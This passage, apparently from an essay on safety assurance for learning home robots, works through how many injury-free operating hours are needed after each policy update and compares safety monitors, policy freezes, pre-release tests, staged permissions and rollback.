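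highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

To show that its robots' injury rate is below one per 100,000 hours of operation, the company needs 300,000 hours without an injury. If 1,000 robots each work four hours a day, they reach that total in 75 days.

| Rate to rule out | Hours without an injury | Time for 1,000 robots at four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 7.5 days |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 75 days |
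| One per million hours | 3 million | about 2 years |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | about 20 years |

A policy that the company replaces every 30 days collects only 120,000 hours before the count restarts, enough to rule out injury rates above one per 40,000 hours. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 119 days.

These totals assume that owners report every injury. If they report only half, the company needs 150 days instead of 75. If toddlers are nearby during only 5% of the working time, 300,000 hours include only 15,000 with toddlers, and the rate during those hours could be as high as one injury per 5,000 hours. One injury per 100,000 hours is also not a strict target for anything worse than a bruise, because it permits 146 injuries a year in 10,000 homes where the robot works four hours a day.

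With 2,500 robots, the company could collect all 300,000 hours within a month, but it would be testing an unproven policy in people's homes. If the true injury rate were one per 10,000 hours, about 30 people would be hurt by the time it had collected all the hours, although it would see the first injuries early enough to stop.

The company could argue that part of the old evidence still counts. If the update changes only how the robot grips bowls, the hours it spent walking to the cupboard should remain relevant. This is difficult to argue for a neural network, because retraining can unintentionally change other skills. A shadow deployment, which AMLAS mentions as a form of testing, can help. The new policy receives the same camera images as the old one, but only the old one moves the robot. Engineers can compare the two over 100,000 hours without exposing anyone to the new version. They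 can see where the new policy would act differently, but not what would happen next, since every image comes from a scene shaped by the old policy's actions.

### Does only the monitor need this evidence?

A company with a fixed monitor might reply that the policy doesn't need 300,000 hours of its own. If the monitor blocks every dangerous command, it doesn't matter which policy proposed the command, so the monitor's record still counts after each policy update.

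This reply works well for limits on speed, force and location, which stay the same whatever the policy has learned. Engineers can also test a speed limiter thousands of times in a week without a person in the room.

The reply is weaker when the monitor has to recognise something, because the risk then also depends on how often the policy needs correcting:

dangerous movements per hour = attempts per hour × share that the monitor misses

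Suppose that under the old policy, the robot starts to swing a plate too close to someone once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these movements. One dangerous movement then gets through per 100,000 hours. If the robot starts such a movement once an hour under the new policy, the same monitor lets one through per 1,000 hours, which makes the robot 100 times more dangerous.

The company can measure attempts quickly. In 1,000 hours of testing, the old policy would trigger the monitor about ten times and the new one about 1,000 times. A sudden rise is therefore a useful warning before release, long before injury statistics could show a difference. The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses the same share of attempts from both policies, which may be false if the new policy approaches people from an angle that the monitor covers poorly.

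Some harms come from actions that the monitor would not recognise as dangerous. The robot may leave the dishwasher door open and walk away at a safe speed, and someone may trip over the door an hour later. It may put a chipped glass in the cupboard, or move a detergent tablet to a shelf that a two-year-old can reach. The company can add a rule for each of these, and a sensor can easily check whether the door is shut. But Woodman and colleagues admit that even their extended checklist can't cover every hazard.

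A good monitor might prevent most of the injuries that a learning robot would otherwise cause, but it doesn't reduce the hours of operation needed to show that the remaining injuries are rare. To rule out a rate of more than one injury from an open door or chipped glass per 100,000 hours, the company still needs to run the robot for 300,000 hours with that policy.

### Controlling what an update can change

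The most restrictive option is to freeze the policy. The robot can still store facts, such as which cupboard holds the mugs, but it learns no new movements until the next release. Freezing gives the field data time to accumulate. If the company released four policies a year instead of 12, each would reach 300,000 hours after 75 days. The company would then have about two weeks between learning that the policy met its target and replacing it. Keeping a policy for a year would make the evidence far more useful, but the robot would keep making the same mistakes, such as dropping a saucepan lid, all year. The company would have to break the freeze to fix a dangerous fault.

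Tests before each update allow more learning, because the company can change anything as long as the new version passes. For the dishwasher robot, the tests could include a force gauge in the hand, recordings of children, deliberate sensor faults and several hundred unloadings. They catch large changes, such as the tighter grip that injured the visitor's finger, but not rare dangerous events. Twenty robots working 20 hours a day in test kitchens for a week would collect 2,800 hours, enough to rule out only rates above one such event per 930 hours. The company also has to add new tests regularly, or its engineers will gradually tune the policy to the old ones.

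Staged permissions let the robot learn in the home, but only within limits that widen as evidence accumulates. It might start with plastic bowls when nobody is in the kitchen, go on to plates with an adult present, and handle glasses months later. This approach suits facts and skills that vary between households, since no test kitchen can fully reproduce that variation. Because the stages differ in kind, evidence from one may not apply to the next. A thousand hours in an empty kitchen show that the robot can stack bowls, but they provide little evidence of what it does when somebody reaches past it for a spoon. Each new stage therefore needs its own first trials, with a slower robot and an adult who knows how to stop it safely.

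Rollback, which restores the previous version after a problem, allows the most learning because the company can release almost any update it can undo. However, it may not discover a problem until somebody is hurt. Rollback is much safer when the company sends an update to a few homes first. Suppose the company has 1,000 robots, an update raises the injury rate to one per 1,000 hours of operation, and finding the cause and restoring the old version takes two days. If all the robots have the update, they will injure about eight more people in those two days. If only 50 have it, the first injury will take about five days to appear, but on average fewer than one more will follow before the rollback.

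Reverting to an earlier policy also requires careful timing, because a robot shouldn't switch while holding a stack of plates. The household has to know about the change too. If the newer version always closed the dishwasher door and the older one sometimes leaves it open, somebody may trip over a door they had stopped checking.
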